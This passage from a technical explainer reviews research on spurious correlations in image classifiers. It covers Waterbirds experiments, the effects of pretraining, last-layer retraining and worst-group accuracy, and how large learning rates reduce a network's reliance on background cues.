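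Qiu and colleagues tested whether the cue and core feature also occupy separate parts of the network in image data. They retrained the last layer once for each feature and counted the neurons with large weights. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, they found 135 neurons for the core feature and 72 for the cue, with 6 in both groups. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 5 of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, so the small overlap is weak evidence that training separates the features. It also doesn't show whether the features share earlier layers.

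### Why pretraining changes the problem

In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the cue is the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs. The other 240 of the 4,795 photographs are the minority examples. Qiu and colleagues report that networks with random initial weights failed to learn the core feature at all. The cue may not be the only reason they never learned it within the training budget. The training set may also be too small for a network to learn to recognise birds from scratch, even when the background is uninformative.

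A pretrained network has already done most of this feature learning. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer on a small set of Waterbirds photographs with balanced backgrounds. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background, was 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. With a larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, worst-group accuracy was 94% without this extra training and 94.3% with it.

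A weighted sum of the neurons' outputs in the last hidden layer of a pretrained network nearly determines the type of bird, whereas no proper subset of a parity's coordinates correlates with the label. If we treat those outputs as the inputs, the core feature behaves like a function of degree 1. This is an analogy, since the outputs are not uniform ±1 coordinates, but it explains why the n^k bounds do not apply. The bounds for a fixed parity also require initial weights that do not favour any target over another, and pretrained weights already contain information about birds.

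The earlier estimate of the total training time, T₀ + (T − T₀)/(1 − ρ²), may also explain why pretrained networks are less sensitive to λ. If pretraining makes the core feature about as quick to learn as the cue, the core feature's time T is close to the cue's time T₀, and the second term is close to zero even when λ is high.

Waterbirds is an unusually favourable case, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it as a main test of feature learning. On satellite images and chest X-rays, which look much less like ImageNet photographs, training on the target data consistently improved the hidden layers. On the satellite images, a ResNet-50 with random initial weights was still not competitive with pretrained networks.

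### Reading the core feature from the hidden layers

Pretrained networks can still rely on a cue even when they can recognise the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different values of λ. They then tested them on ordinary photographs and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

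| Cue agreement in training | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognised birds almost equally well in all three cases, but a misleading background often overruled the bird. This is learning without using.

Izmailov and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce reliance on cues mostly correct the last layer. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 90.6% for group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. After they retrained the last layer of each network on balanced data, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six image and text datasets, none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after this retraining. The length of training also had little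 effect on the retrained accuracy, so these pretrained networks showed little sign of a long delay.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern without pretraining. They trained a smaller network on pictures whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the cue, and whose bottom half showed the core feature. When the cue always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a linear classifier could read the core feature from the last hidden layer with high accuracy when the bottom half showed one of two digits or one of two types of clothing, though not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. At λ = 0.99 and 0.95, it could read all three core features well.

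*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* had reported that networks rely entirely on the easiest feature in data of this kind, but it measured only their predictions. The decoding results fit the earlier gradient calculation. When the cue always predicts the label, the network has little time to learn the core feature, so it is more likely to learn an easy core feature than a hard one.

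Hidden layers do not always preserve the core feature so well. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves that ordinary training learns core features only if their noise (the part of the label that a feature cannot predict) is much smaller than the cue's. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training improved the accuracy of a retrained last layer when the core feature was less noisy than the cue, and reduced it when the core feature was noisier. This problem does not arise in the Boolean data, where the core feature determines every label, but photographs can be ambiguous or mislabeled.

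### Larger learning rates

The learning rate can change how much a network relies on a cue, even without pretraining. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at many learning rates, usually until they classified every training example correctly. They then tested them on data where the cue was useless. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy that Barsbey and colleagues obtained by changing only the learning rate:

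| Core feature | Cue | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer parity | Shorter parity | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Shape of a digit | Its colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Left digit | Brighter right digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | Handwritten digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

The parity data follow the design of Qiu and colleagues, with λ = 0.9 and 10,000 training examples. At the worst learning rate, a network could fit all its training examples and still score little better on the test than the 50% it would get by outputting only the cue. This suggests that it had memorised the minority examples.

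The size of the effect depended on the network. For coloured digits, it was about 31 percentage points with a ResNet-50 but only 3 with a fully connected network. For a pretrained Swin Transformer trained on celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.2%. Qiu and colleagues used a default learning rate for their image experiments, so the damage they measured in networks trained from scratch might have differed at another rate.

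Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes on minority examples, where the cue is misleading. At a large learning rate, the network's outputs grow quickly after it learns the cue. The loss on minority examples grows roughly in proportion to the output, while the loss on correctly classified examples shrinks exponentially. With two classes and λ = 0.9, the best output for the cue is about 2.2, and minority examples then contribute 71% of the logistic loss. If the output overshoots to 5, they contribute 99%.

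Repeating the calculation behind 4λ(1 − λ) with an output of 5 for the cue gives a core feature gradient that is 21% of its size without a cue, down from 36%. The cue's gradient now pushes the cue's output down. In the idealised network with separate parts, overshooting therefore weakens the cue and does not strengthen the signal for the core feature. Barsbey and colleagues prove a related result, that the gradient on the cue's part of the network can become much larger than the gradient on the core part. But they assume that the core part has already settled on a stable rule, so the result does not explain how the network learns that rule.

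In experiments with a ResNet-18, accuracy was higher in runs where minority examples reached a larger peak share of the batch loss. This agrees with the proposed mechanism but does not establish it, because the learning rate could affect accuracy and the peak share independently. Tuning other settings could also produce similar accuracy. On photographs paired with digits, the best accuracy was 47.5% from varying the learning rate, 47.1% from varying weight decay and 46.4% from varying momentum.

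The study mainly measures final accuracy, not learning time. Continuing to train until the loss was below 0.00001 hardly changed the accuracy at either low or high learning rates, so the networks with low learning rates had stopped improving on the core feature with the available data, rather than just learning it more slowly. The study also found that neurons in the hidden layers responded more selectively to the true classes at high learning rates. But this measure does not show how accurately a new last layer could predict the core feature, so it cannot fully distinguish networks that never learned the feature from networks that learned it but did not use it.

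Barsbey and colleagues tested timing by starting a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and lowering it to 0.001 after different numbers of steps. The first 1,000 steps at the high rate, about two passes through the data, gave almost all of its benefit. The images were ordinary photographs with no added cue. The researchers suggest that high learning rates help here by reducing reliance on hidden cues such as backgrounds, and their networks did focus less on backgrounds at high rates. A general improvement in learning from limited data could also explain the gain. Repeating the experiments with artificial cues at λ = 0.5 would show how much of the benefit depends on the cue.
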